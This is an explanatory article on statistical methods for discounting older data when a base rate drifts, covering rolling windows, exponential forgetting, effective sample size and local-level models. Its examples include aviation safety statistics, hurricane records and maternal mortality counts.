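# Discounting older cases when a base rate drifts over time

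## What does it mean for a base rate to drift?

A base rate is the frequency of an event within a reference class, which is the set of past cases a forecaster judges similar enough to learn from. It can be measured per case or per unit of time. Examples include the share of new restaurants that close within a year and the number of passenger deaths per airline boarding. Forecasters like to start from base rates because most of the events they care about resemble something that has happened before.

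Estimating a base rate from past cases works best when the true frequency stays constant, but it often changes over time. This change is called drift, and statisticians call a drifting rate nonstationary. Once a rate has drifted, old cases mislead, but a forecaster who discards them may have too few left to learn from. The usual compromise is discounting, which gives old cases less weight than recent ones. How steeply to discount is an open question in any field with a short record and a fast-changing subject. In AI forecasting, for example, forecasters disagree about whether to give any weight to the centuries before computers.

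### Fifty years of flying

Air travel is a case where the rate has moved a very long way. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT published a worldwide count of passenger deaths from accidents and deliberate attacks, set against passenger boardings. From 1968 to 1977, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings. From 2018 to 2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, about 39 times safer. (Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* gives the same figures decade by decade.)

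Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2017 had averaged the whole fifty-year record. Decades with more boardings should count for more, and weighting them requires traffic numbers, which IndexMundi's *World* gives by year from 1970. With rough guesses for 1968, 1969 and 1972, which are missing, the average comes to about 1 death per 1.8 million boardings, nearly eight times the rate of the following five years. The plain mean of the five decade rates would have been fifteen times that later rate.

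Running the same exercise at the end of each earlier decade gives this:

| Period to forecast | Actual rate, 1 death per | Average of all years since 1968, 1 death per | All-years average too high by | Latest decade alone too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 350,000 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 540,000 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 770,000 | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |
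| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 1.1 million | 7.0 times | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.8 million | 7.7 times | 1.7 times |

Both methods overestimated the rate every time because it kept falling. The estimate from the latest decade alone was never more than three times the actual rate, but the all-years average became less accurate as data accumulated. About half of the deaths in those fifty years happened in the first twenty, when airlines carried only about 15% of the period's passengers.

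### What the ordinary estimate takes for granted

The ordinary estimate of a base rate is s/n, the number of successes divided by the number of cases, where a "success" is any occurrence of the event, even a bad one. This estimate can be unreliable in small samples. For example, ten years without an accident give an implausible rate of zero. The standard fix is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of the event in the next case as (s+1)/(n+2). The rule is derived by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, updating on the n cases by Bayes' rule, and taking the mean of the resulting distribution. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with the event and one without. After ten years without an accident, the rule gives a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, of an accident in the eleventh.

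Both formulas use only s and n, so they ignore the order of the cases. Suppose one airline had an accident in each of the first five years of a ten-year record and none since, while another had five clean years and then an accident in each of the next five. The ordinary estimate is 5/10 for both, and Laplace's rule gives 6/12 for both, though almost everyone would feel safer flying with the first. The formulas can't distinguish the two airlines because each assumes a constant rate, and under a constant rate the order of the cases carries no information. This property is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases leaves the probability of the record unchanged. Laplace's rule therefore doesn't correct for drift. Its two imaginary cases can noticeably change the estimate when n is ten, but they have almost no effect when n is about 70 billion boardings, and the estimate is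 still wrong by a factor of nearly eight.

Ordinary regression implicitly makes the same assumption. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, points out that a regression with constant coefficients, run across several regimes, gives at best an average of them. He also shows why letting the coefficients differ freely at every date fails. For a base rate, that would mean setting the rate to 1 in every year when the event happened and to 0 in every other year, which fits the past perfectly but gives no basis for predicting the next year. The data alone don't determine how much of the variation is drift and how much is luck, so a forecaster has to assume something about how the rate can move.

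### The ways a rate can move

Machine-learning researchers call this problem concept drift. An early survey, *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), similarly notes that a method for adapting to change needs an assumption about the type of change. The type matters because different types affect old cases differently.

A sudden break is a lasting change in the rate at one date. After a true break, a case from the year before it is as out of date as one from thirty years before it. The textbook example is British coal mining, which had 191 disasters (accidents that killed ten people or more) between 1851 and 1962. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) relays an older suggestion that most of the fall in their frequency came abruptly, around 1887–1895, at about the time the Miners' Federation emerged. But *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov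 random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) notes that one can't tell by eye whether the drop was abrupt or gradual, and that statisticians have modelled it both ways. It finds a sharp drop more plausible, partly because of knowledge about safety regulation that isn't in the disaster counts.

In gradual drift the rate wanders by small steps, with no settled direction. Vansteenberghe mentions a company's beta, the sensitivity of its share price to the market, which moves as the company's debts and lines of business change. Here old cases go stale little by little: last year's are nearly as good as this year's, and those from decades ago may be worth very little. (The machine-learning literature often uses "gradual" for something else. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) it means that a new pattern progressively takes over from an old one, and a slow slide through intermediate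 stages is "incremental" drift.)

The airline record is closest to a steady trend, in which old cases are poor evidence of the current level but good evidence of how fast it is changing. Between 1968–1977 and 2008–2017, the death rate fell by about 7.5% a year. Extending that decline to the middle of 2018–2022 gives 1 death per 14 million boardings, close to the 1 per 13.7 million that Barnett and Reig Torra found. Any average of past rates would have been further from the actual figure.

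This owes something to hindsight, though, since trends do stop. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of credit-card fraud after cards with RFID chips arrived. New kinds of fraud spread as customers get the new cards, and the drift ends once everyone has one. In aviation, the same trend continued to 2025 would give about 1 death per 21 million boardings. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports 78 deaths per billion passengers for that year in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, or about 1 per 12.8 million. Its measure differs from Barnett's, and single years are very noisy, so this is weak evidence that the trend has slowed.

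When a base rate drifts in a cycle, it returns to earlier levels. Seasons are the plain example, also used in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026). Last January is a better guide to this January's snowfall than last July is, so a rule that weights cases by age alone will get a cycle wrong. Cycles longer than the available record are also easily mistaken for trends. *Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century* finds that the increase in major hurricanes since the 1970s was a recovery from a deep minimum in the 1960s–1980s, so someone whose data began in 1970 would have seen only the rise.

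### When only the record has moved

The recorded frequency can change while the true one stays the same, for instance because recording improves. Aircraft began routine reconnaissance of Atlantic storms only in the mid-1940s, and global satellite coverage dates from about 1980, so early observers could miss storms that later ones would catch. After correcting for such changes, the same hurricane study concludes that the recorded rise since the nineteenth century is probably not a true climate trend. This conclusion is disputed. *Atlantic tropical cyclones downscaled from climate reanalyses show increasing activity* uses reconstructions of past weather and finds that activity has risen over 150 years.

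If the first study is right, discounting the early record helps because the early counts are the faulty ones, though extrapolating the rise would still be a mistake. But discounting can also hurt. American states added a pregnancy checkbox to their death certificates at different times, which caught some maternal deaths that officials would have missed but, as Our World in Data explains, also led to other deaths being misclassified as maternal. Joseph, Lisonkova and colleagues (2024) recounted maternal deaths, including only those where the certificate mentioned pregnancy among the causes. TechTarget reports that between 1999–2002 and 2018–2021, maternal deaths per 100,000 live births rose from 9.65 to 23.6 by the official method, but only from 10.2 to 10.4 by the alternative count. A later analysis, described in CIDRAP's *Death certificate changes inflate US maternal fatalities*, linked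 the checkbox to a 66% increase in the reported rate, with a confidence interval that reaches down to 14%. A forecaster who gave more weight to recent years in the official series would have relied more on the worse data.

A change in which cases belong to the class can also look like drift. In 2018–2022, the death risk in the two safer groups of countries was about 1 per 80 million boardings, and in the remaining countries it was 36.5 times that of the safest group. Together with the world figure, this implies that the riskier countries had roughly 14% of boardings. If their share doubled, the world rate would return to about 1 per 7.5 million, slightly worse than in 2008–2017, even if no country became less safe.

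The definition of a class can also affect whether its rate appears to rise or fall. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that transmission of Covid-19 on aeroplanes led to around 4,760 deaths worldwide by the end of 2022, but they exclude these from the headline rate. That is sensible, since many of the victims were probably not passengers, but including them would at least quadruple the rate for 2018–2022 and turn the latest fall into a rise. Similarly, ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while the count by IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, rose from seven to eight, presumably because the two define the class differently.

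### What old cases buy, and what they cost

When the drift is real, old cases still have something to offer. A standard measure of how good an estimate is, its expected squared error, splits exactly into two parts:

expected squared error = variance + bias²

Variance is how much the estimate would differ between reruns of history with the same underlying rates. Bias is the gap between the estimate's average over those reruns and the true current rate. Adding cases of any age usually lowers the variance, but adding old ones may raise the bias if the rate has since changed.

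Variance is easy to underestimate in a record as large as aviation's. The safer two groups of countries had 153 passenger deaths in 2018–2022, and 123 were in a single China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, the risk would have been about 1 per 400 million boardings instead of 1 per 80 million. Deaths in the same crash aren't independent events, so the estimate rests on seven accidents, however many billion boardings it covers. IATA's yearly totals swing for the same reason, from 72 deaths on board in 2023 to 244 in 2024 and 394 in 2025.

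Suppose the current rate of some event is 20%, and a forecaster has 20 recent cases. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is then about 9 percentage points. Adding 60 older cases cuts the variance to less than a third. If the older cases pull the average up to 23%, the typical error falls to under 6 points, so including them is clearly better despite their bias. If they pull it up to 30%, the typical error rises to about 11 points, and the forecaster would do better with only the 20 recent cases.

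In practice, the forecaster doesn't know which of these situations they are in. They can estimate the variance from the cases themselves, but the bias is measured from the current rate, which is unknown. Comparing old cases with recent ones gives some idea of the bias, but the comparison is unreliable when recent cases are few, which is also when the forecaster needs the old ones.

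## How do rolling windows and exponential forgetting work?

A forecaster can't measure the bias of old cases directly, so the simplest discounting methods weight cases by age, using a rule fixed in advance. A rolling window counts the last N periods equally and ignores everything earlier. Exponential forgetting gives a case of age k the weight λ^k, where the discount factor λ is between 0 and 1. Luxenberg and Boyd (2024), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, trace exponential weights to Poisson in the nineteenth century and their introduction into statistics to a 1956 method for forecasting demand.

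This example compares the rules on an invented 40-year record. An event occurred in years 2, 4, 7, 9, 12, 14, 17, 19, 27 and 36, and a forecaster wants to estimate its chance in year 41. The full record gives 10/40, or 25%, but eight of the ten events fell in the first 20 years.

### The two rules, step by step

With a rolling window of 20 years, the forecaster does the following at the end of each year:

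1. Add the year's result to a list (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't).
2. If the list now holds more than 20 results, delete the oldest.
3. Divide the number of events on the list by the length of the list.

After year 40 the list covers years 21 to 40. It contains two events, so the estimate is 10%.

Exponential forgetting needs no list, only two running totals, a for successes and b for failures. Each year the forecaster updates them:

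a ← λa + success

b ← λb + failure

Here "success" is 1 in a year with the event and 0 otherwise, and "failure" is the reverse. The estimate is a/(a+b).

Suppose λ = 0.9 and both totals start at zero. Year 1 has no event, so a = 0 and b = 1. Year 2 has one, so a = 1 and b = 0.9, and the estimate is 1/1.9, or 53%. After another year without an event, a = 0.9, b = 1.81 and the estimate is 33%. These early estimates swing widely because they draw on so few years. By the end of year 40, a is 1.34 and b is 8.52, which gives 13.6%.

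Each update multiplies the weight of every earlier case by λ, so a case of age k has weight λ^k. In year 40, the event from year 36 has a weight of 0.66 and makes up about half of *a*. The event from year 19 has a weight of 0.11.

A half-life is usually easier to think about than λ. It is the age H at which λ^H = ½, so

H = ln 2 / (−ln λ)

A λ of 0.9 gives a half-life of 6.6 years. For a half-life of H years, λ = 2^(−1/H), so a ten-year half-life requires a λ of about 0.933.

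The totals a and b also define a Beta distribution, which shows how plausible each rate between 0 and 1 is. Its mean is a/(a+b), and it gets narrower as a+b grows. Without discounting, starting from a = b = 1 gives Laplace's rule. *Active Search for High Recall* (2017) applies either a forgetting factor or a sliding window to the success and failure counts of a Beta distribution.

### When an old event leaves the window

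The two rules differ most in how they let go of a case. The table follows the estimates through some of the later years.

| End of year | Event that year? | Event leaving the 20-year window | All years | Last 20 years | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | – | 40% | 40% | 39.8% |
| 26 | No | – | 30.8% | 30% | 19.9% |
| 27 | Yes | Year 7 | 33.3% | 30% | 28.4% |
| 35 | No | – | 25.7% | 15% | 11.8% |
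| 36 | Yes | – | 27.8% | 20% | 20.8% |
| 37 | No | Year 17 | 27.0% | 15% | 18.7% |
| 38 | No | – | 26.3% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 39 | No | Year 19 | 25.6% | 10% | 15.1% |
| 40 | No | – | 25.0% | 10% | 13.6% |

In year 27 the event occurs for the first time in eight years, but the window estimate doesn't change, because the event of year 7 drops out of the window at the same time. The event doesn't occur in year 38 or year 39, yet the estimate stays the same in one of those years and falls by a third in the other, because of what happened twenty years earlier. *On the nature of the stock market*, which simulates traders who learn from past returns, uses exponential weights because a moving-window estimate jumps whenever an unusual data point drops out.

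Under exponential forgetting, each year without an event lowers the estimate by about a tenth of its value, regardless of what happened long ago. If the event never occurred again, the window estimate would stay at 10% through year 46, drop to 5% in year 47 and reach zero in year 56. The forgetting estimate would be 6.4% in year 47 and 2.5% in year 56, but would never reach zero.

Exponential forgetting is smooth only in how it discounts old cases, though. It reacts more sharply to new events than a 20-year window does, because the newest year has about 10% of the total weight at λ = 0.9, against 5% in the window. It also never drops old cases completely. In year 40 the first twenty years still carry 11% of the weight, and because the event was so common then, they add about 4 percentage points to the estimate, which accounts for most of the gap between 13.6% and 10%.

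### How much data is left after discounting?

There are two common answers, and at λ = 0.9 one is nearly twice the other.

The weights sum to 1 + λ + λ² + …, which approaches 1/(1−λ) as the record gets longer. At λ = 0.9 that limit is 10. The sum a+b approaches the same limit, so a long record counts as ten cases in the Beta distribution.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. The general formula, given for example in WeightIt's *Compute effective sample size of weighted sample*, a help page for a statistics package, is

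effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For exponential weights on a long record this comes to (1+λ)/(1−λ), which is 19 at λ = 0.9.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the cases are independent and each has variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)². At λ = 0.9, the weights sum to 10 and their squares to 5.26, so the variance is σ² × 5.26/100, or σ²/19, the same as for an ordinary average of 19 cases. With just two cases, weighted 1 and 0.5, the weights sum to 1.5 but the effective sample size is 1.8. It is larger than the sum because the half-weighted case is still a separate draw, and averaging separate draws reduces the effect of chance.

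The figure of 19 measures how much averaging reduces the error from luck if the rate is constant. For a rate near 13.6%, that error would typically be about 8 percentage points. The Beta distribution's standard deviation is larger, about 10 points, because it counts an old case as only a fraction of a case.

If the rate does drift, that extra width is appropriate. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, compare exponential weights with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts. In the long run, the filter can produce the same weights. Their formulas imply that when the quantity drifts at the speed for which λ = 0.9 is right, the variance of the estimate of its current level is σ²/10. Slightly more than half of this is chance variation in the cases, the σ²/19 from before, and the rest is drift since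 the old cases occurred. A forecaster who wants error bars on the current rate should therefore divide σ² by 10 rather than 19, because σ²/19 leaves out the drift.

The literature uses the symbol N_eff for both numbers. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) uses it for 1/(1−λ), which is 10, while *Noise-resilient collective order through temporal memory in self-propelled particles* (2026) uses it for the effective sample size, which is 19 for the same weights.

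For matching a window to a discount factor, 19 is the right number. A 19-year window has the same variance as λ = 0.9 when the rate is constant. The average age of its cases is also the same, at nine years, so both estimates lag equally far behind a steady trend. (This is why the example pairs λ = 0.9 with a window of 20 years instead of 10.)

| λ | Half-life in periods | Sum of weights | Effective sample size |
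|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 39 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 100 | 199 |

These are upper limits. According to *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026), the effective sample size depends mainly on the smoothing parameter and hardly at all on the number of cases. At λ = 0.9, the 40-year record has an effective sample size of 18.4, and adding a thousand earlier years would raise it by about half a case. The reasoning is less clear for a drifting series, according to the same paper, because variances change and cases may be correlated. Correlation can greatly reduce the actual amount of information, as when many deaths come from a single plane crash.

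### What should the estimate fall back on?

Forecasters often begin with a prior, an opinion about the rate before seeing the data. Plain exponential forgetting discounts the prior along with the data. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) shows this for regression, where the term for the prior is multiplied by λ at every step. If the forecaster in the example had started from Laplace's two imaginary cases, together they would count as only 0.03 of a case after 40 years, and the estimate would be 13.7% instead of 13.6%.

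If new cases stop arriving, a forecaster who goes on discounting keeps the old best guess but becomes less and less sure of it. This is forgetting towards ignorance. Suppose that nobody keeps records in years 41 to 60. Both totals shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 13.6%, but after ten years the standard deviation has risen from 10 percentage points to 16. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) derives this for discounted Beta counts, showing that without new data the mean stays the same and the variance grows.

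By year 60 the two totals add up to only 1.2 cases, so if the event occurs in year 61, the estimate jumps from 13.6% to 55%. Hill and Rodrigues (2022), in *Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting*, describe the general problem, known as blow-up, in which a method discards old information faster than new information arrives and becomes unstable and oversensitive to noise.

The usual remedy is to forget towards a fixed distribution, with a₀ imaginary successes and b₀ imaginary failures:

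a ← λa + (1−λ)a₀ + success

b ← λb + (1−λ)b₀ + failure

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives this update in slightly different notation. (Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly between options whose success rates are unknown.) Each year, forgetting removes a fraction 1−λ of the totals and the new term adds the same fraction of the imaginary cases, so a and b drift towards a₀ and b₀ when no data arrive. Engineers call methods like this update stabilized forgetting, and *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* (2018) traces them to work by Kulhavý and Zarrop in 1993.

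Suppose the forecaster knows from similar places that the event's long-run rate is 25%, and gives that knowledge the weight of four cases, so a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 3. The estimate in year 40 is then 16.9%. After a 20-year gap in the records it rises to 22.4%, and an event in year 61 raises it to 35%, a much smaller jump than before.

The choice between the two updates depends on where the rate is likely to go between observations. Forgetting towards a long-run rate is right when the rate tends to return to a usual level. In a stable climate, for example, a run of wet years is weak evidence about how often droughts will occur thirty years later. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) treats a case where success rates keep reverting to a mean. In that case, exact Bayesian updating discounts old data geometrically and moves the estimate towards the prior mean when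 recent observations are few.

When changes tend to last, it is safer to let the estimate become more uncertain as old cases are discounted than to pull it back towards a fixed long-run average. In airline safety, for example, a forecaster in 2017 who took the fifty-year average as the long-run death rate would have kept pulling the estimate towards a level nearly eight times too high, and the death rate was not going to return to that level.

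The strength of the anchor, a₀+b₀, matters as much as its position. Discounting limits the total weight of the data to 1/(1−λ), so the data can't swamp the prior as they eventually would any reasonable prior in ordinary Bayesian updating. In the example, four imaginary cases keep at least 4/14 of the weight however long the record grows. Even Laplace's two cases, which pull the estimate towards 50%, raise it from 13.6% without a prior to 19.7% if the forecaster keeps replenishing them.

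### Discounting by time instead of by case

The example has exactly one case per year, so discounting per case and discounting per year give the same weights. Real cases often arrive unevenly. If the record switched to ten cases a year and the forecaster kept multiplying by 0.9 at every case, five years would shrink an earlier case's weight to 0.9^50, or 0.5%, of what it was. Discounting once a year would leave it at 59%. Having more cases in those five years doesn't mean the rate drifted faster.

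Gaps cause the opposite error. If no cases arrive for twenty years, a rule that discounts per case still gives the last case before the gap a weight of 0.9 when the next one arrives, as though it were recent. Discounting by time, with weights multiplied by 0.9 each year, gives it a weight of 0.12.

bayesianbandits' *Choosing and Tuning a Decay Rate*, a guide to a software library, describes the problem in an online shop. The shop's program makes thousands of recommendations a day, but customers' tastes shift over weeks or months. If the program discounts with every observation, the amount of forgetting depends on how busy the site is. The guide recommends leaving the updates undiscounted and running a separate decay step on a schedule, for example once a night.

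In general, the forecaster should multiply both totals by λ^Δ, where Δ is the time since the last update, and then add the new successes and failures. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) writes the same weight as e^(−Δ/τ), where τ is the time scale, and finds that the effective window is about 2τ when observations are frequent and regular. A λ of 0.9 per year corresponds to a τ of 9.5 years, which again gives an effective window of 19 years. More frequent observation adds cases to that window without shortening it.

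Sometimes the cases themselves change the base rate. A new surgeon's complication rate may fall with every operation and stay the same over a long holiday, so it is better to discount older cases by the number of operations since then than by the time elapsed. Raj and Kalyani make a similar distinction between "rested" options, whose success rates change only with use, and "restless" ones, whose rates change all the time. Screening papers for a literature review is probably closer to the rested kind, since every relevant paper found leaves fewer to find. *Autodiscover* (2026), a system for that task, decays an option's counts just before adding a new result for it.

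### Weighting the likelihood

Running totals work for a simple rate. If the chance of the event also depends on other things, such as the weather or the size of a company, there may be no pair of totals to discount. The more general approach weights each case's contribution to the likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data.

For a candidate rate p, the log-likelihood of a single year is ln p if the event occurred and ln(1−p) if it didn't. Multiplying each year's term by λ^k and adding them up gives

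weighted log-likelihood = a ln p + b ln(1−p)

where a and b are the same discounted totals as before, starting from zero. The expression is largest where its slope, a/p − b/(1−p), is zero. That happens at p = a/(a+b), which is 13.6% in the example. The two-line update is therefore a special case of a method that works for any model with a likelihood. Luxenberg and Boyd include logistic regression, in which the chance of the event varies with other measured quantities. Donker van Heel and Shephard cite a 1997 model by Dixon and Coles that weighted football results in much the same way. The cost is that many of these models lack a simple update, so the forecaster has to keep the old cases and refit.

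McCarthy and Jensen (2016) give a Bayesian version in *Power Weighted Densities for Time Series Data*. They raise the likelihood of each case to the power λ^k, which is the same as multiplying its logarithm by λ^k, and then multiply by the prior as usual. A rolling window is the same method with a power of 1 for cases from the last N periods, which count fully, and 0 for older cases, which have no effect.

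McCarthy and Jensen don't discount the prior. For a base rate, this gives exactly the same answer as forgetting towards that prior. With Laplace's prior, the estimate is 19.7%, six percentage points higher than the 13.7% it would be if the prior were discounted along with the data.

They also object to rolling windows because it is hard to describe a process for which a window would be the right method. Taken literally, a window treats the rate as fixed for the last N periods and earlier cases as uninformative about it. The window then has to start exactly where the old cases stop being relevant, but a rolling window's start moves forward every year.

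Power weighting is simple because it doesn't require a model of how the rate changes. But a likelihood raised to the power 0.5 is no longer the probability of any possible outcome. The width of the resulting distribution is believable only if the weights fairly measure how relevant the old cases are.

Donker van Heel and Shephard build the long-run rate into the weighted likelihood itself. For each past period they mix the log-likelihood of what happened with the log-likelihood to be expected on average over the long run. They give the actual data a share α of the weight and the long-run average a share 1−α. For a base rate with one case per period, this reduces to

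estimate = α × (exponentially weighted average) + (1−α) × (long-run rate)

With α = 0.7, one of the values used in the simulations, and a long-run rate of 25%, the estimate for year 40 is 17.0%. Adding four imaginary cases gave almost the same estimate, 16.9%.

Their method also gives different forecasts for different dates. For each further period ahead, they add the long-run term again, and the weight of the actual data shrinks. In the example, the chance of the event is 17.2% for year 41 and 19.9% for year 50. This is sensible if the rate does tend to return to 25%. But the forecaster needs a source for that figure other than the average of the same 40 years. Otherwise, the early events that the discounting was meant to play down will still influence the forecast through the long-run term.

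## What does a model of a moving rate add?

A time-varying-parameter model gives the forecaster a basis for choosing λ, which so far has been a matter of judgement. Without some idea of how the rate moves, it is hard to defend a half-life of seven years against one of twenty. The model treats the rate as a quantity that changes from period to period and estimates its path from the cases. In the simplest version, the best estimate still discounts older cases exponentially, but λ now follows from how fast the forecaster thinks the rate drifts.

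### A rate that takes small random steps

In the local-level model, the rate moves a little each period and the forecaster sees it only through noise:

rate this period = rate last period + step

observation = rate this period + noise

The steps and the noise each average zero and are independent of each other. When each period has one case, the observation is 1 or 0, and the noise is the observation minus the underlying probability. Let q be the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise.

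Suppose the forecaster's current estimate has an error variance of P, measured in units of the noise variance. Two things happen each period:

1. The rate takes a step, so the error variance of the old estimate rises from P to P + q.
2. A new observation arrives, with an error variance of 1. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. That gives the observation a weight of K = (P+q)/(P+q+1), and the combined estimate has an error variance of (P+q)/(P+q+1), which is K again.

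After many periods the error variance stops changing, so P = K. Substituting this into the formula for K gives K² + qK − q = 0, and the positive solution is

K = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2

Each period, the new estimate is (1−K) times the old one plus K times the new observation. An observation of age k therefore has weight K(1−K)^k, which is exponential forgetting with λ = 1−K.

The economist John Muth published this result in 1960. Milton Friedman had assumed that consumers forecast their income from past income with geometrically declining weights, and Muth asked what kind of income would make this the best forecast. He found that it was income with a lasting component that follows a random walk and a temporary one that vanishes after a single period. Even if the noise isn't normally distributed, no other weighted average of past observations has a smaller expected squared error, as long as the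 variances are right.

If q is zero, the rate never moves, and each successive observation gets a weight of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as it arrives, which produces the ordinary average. If q is small, a short record still gives nearly the ordinary average, and discounting older observations matters only once the record is long enough for drift to build up.

Actuaries use the same weight to update insurance prices. In *The Credibility of the Overall Rate Indication*, Boor derives it from a 1975 paper by Jones and Gerber and uses it to criticise the common practice of updating the current price each year with an average of the last five years' claims. The current price already includes four of those years, so the insurer counts them again, even though only the newest year is new information under the local-level model.

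### From drift to half-life

Rearranging the equation for K gives q = K²/(1−K), or (1−λ)²/λ. Taking the square root,

√q = 1/√λ − √λ

Now write λ as e^(−x), so that the half-life is ln 2/x. The right-hand side becomes e^(x/2) − e^(−x/2), which is x plus a term of about x³/24. Unless forgetting is very fast, that term is negligible, so x ≈ √q and

half-life ≈ 0.69 × (standard deviation of the noise) / (standard deviation of the drift)

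For a yes-or-no event with a rate near 10%, the noise has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the rate typically moves by one percentage point a year, the half-life is 0.69 × 0.3/0.01, or about 21 years.

Few people have an opinion about how far a rate drifts in a year, so it is easier to ask how far it might plausibly move in a generation. Random yearly steps partly cancel, so the typical change over 25 years is only five times the typical change in one year.

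| Typical drift per year | Typical change over 25 years | Weight on the newest case | Half-life, one case a year | Half-life, ten cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 1.7% | 42 years | 13 years |
| 1 point | 5 points | 3.3% | 21 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 points | 10 points | 6.4% | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 points | 25 points | 15% | 4.2 years | 1.3 years |

Doubling the drift halves the half-life, so a forecaster who is unsure of the drift by a factor of two is just as unsure of the half-life. The λ of 0.9 in the 40-year example is a fairly bold choice, because at a rate of 13.6% it implies a typical drift of 3.6 points a year, or 16 points over twenty years.

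The last column shows that the best half-life also depends on the number of cases per year, which discounting by time alone misses. With ten cases a year, the rate drifts no faster, but recent years contain enough cases to do without the old ones, so the best half-life is shorter by a factor of about √10. A single λ is therefore wrong when the number of cases per year grows over time. Boor raises a similar concern about insurance, where a constant noise variance suits a steady number of claims but not a growing business.

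### Yes-or-no events and counts

The local-level model has an obvious flaw for base rates because its random walk can go below 0 or above 1. *Non-Gaussian Structural Time Series Models* (Fernandes, 1990) includes a real example, monthly counts of purse snatchings in a Chicago neighbourhood. A model with bell-curve noise, fitted to the raw counts, can forecast a negative number of thefts.

One remedy is to model the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), as a random walk instead of the rate p. The log-odds can be any number, and converting back always gives a rate between 0 and 1. A step of 0.11 in the log-odds moves a rate of 50% by nearly three points, a rate of 10% by about one point, and a rate of 1% by about a tenth of a point. This assumes that small rates move in proportion to their size, which is often more plausible than a fixed number of points.

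Using the log-odds scale also changes the half-life, which becomes approximately 0.69/(s√(p(1−p))), where p is the rate and s is the typical step. With s = 0.11, the half-life is about 12 years for a rate near 50%, 21 years near 10% and 63 years near 1%. A rare event needs a longer memory because each period provides so little information about its rate.

The drawback is that the simple update no longer works. After one yes-or-no observation, a bell-curve belief about the log-odds is no longer a bell curve, so the forecaster has to approximate it or compute it numerically. The expected rate also changes with the forecast horizon. Even if the current rate were known to be exactly 10%, steps of 0.11 would make the expected rate fifty years later about 12%, because the rate has more room to rise than to fall. Fernandes makes this objection to a similar model for counts, in which the logarithm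 of the rate follows a random walk and the forecast grows with the variance of the drift.

Harvey and Fernandes (1989), in *Time series models for count or qualitative observations*, offered an alternative that keeps the arithmetic simple. For counts, such as accidents per year, the forecaster holds two totals: a for events and b for periods. Between periods both shrink by a discount factor, and then the new data come in:

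a ← λa + count

b ← λb + 1

The totals define a gamma distribution, which describes how plausible each positive rate is and has a mean of a/b. Multiplying both totals by λ leaves the mean unchanged and raises the variance by a factor of 1/λ, much as a step of the random walk would. Suppose a factory has 4, 2 and then 0 accidents in its first three years, and λ is 0.8. The total a goes from 4 to 5.2 to 4.16, and b from 1 to 1.8 to 2.44. The estimate is 1.7 accidents a year, compared with a plain average of 2. The forecast for year 4 has a variance of about 2.6, compared with 1.7 if the rate were known to be 1.7, because it includes uncertainty about the rate as well as random variation in the number of accidents.

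For yes-or-no events, the same idea gives the discounted Beta update of the previous section, so that update is based on a model, though a rather unusual one. Fernandes explains that it specifies how the forecaster's belief spreads out between periods but leaves implicit how the rate itself moves. That is enough for forecasting one period ahead. He recommends simulation for forecasting the full range of outcomes several periods ahead.

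The two approaches also differ in how fast the variance of the estimate grows when there are no new data. In the local-level model with λ = 0.9, each year without data adds the same amount, so the variance roughly doubles after ten years. Harvey and Fernandes's rule for counts multiplies the variance by a constant factor each year, so after ten years it is 2.9 times as large.

A closely related 1979 model by J. Q. Smith, which Fernandes discusses, gives a surprisingly different forecast. It raises the whole distribution to the power λ between periods, which preserves the peak instead of the mean. For a Beta distribution, this amounts to discounting the real cases while keeping Laplace's two imaginary cases at full weight, which raised the estimate in the 40-year example by six percentage points. Such details matter when there are only a handful of effective cases.

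### A rate that jumps

A model with small steps poorly describes a rate that stays constant for years and then changes abruptly. In the Dynamic Belief Model from *Sequential effects* (Yu and Cohen, 2008), the rate keeps its old value with probability α each period. Otherwise, it jumps to a new value drawn at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of the old rate. Before each observation, the forecaster's belief is a weighted average of their previous belief, with weight α, and that fixed distribution, with weight 1−α. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule to update this belief on the observation.

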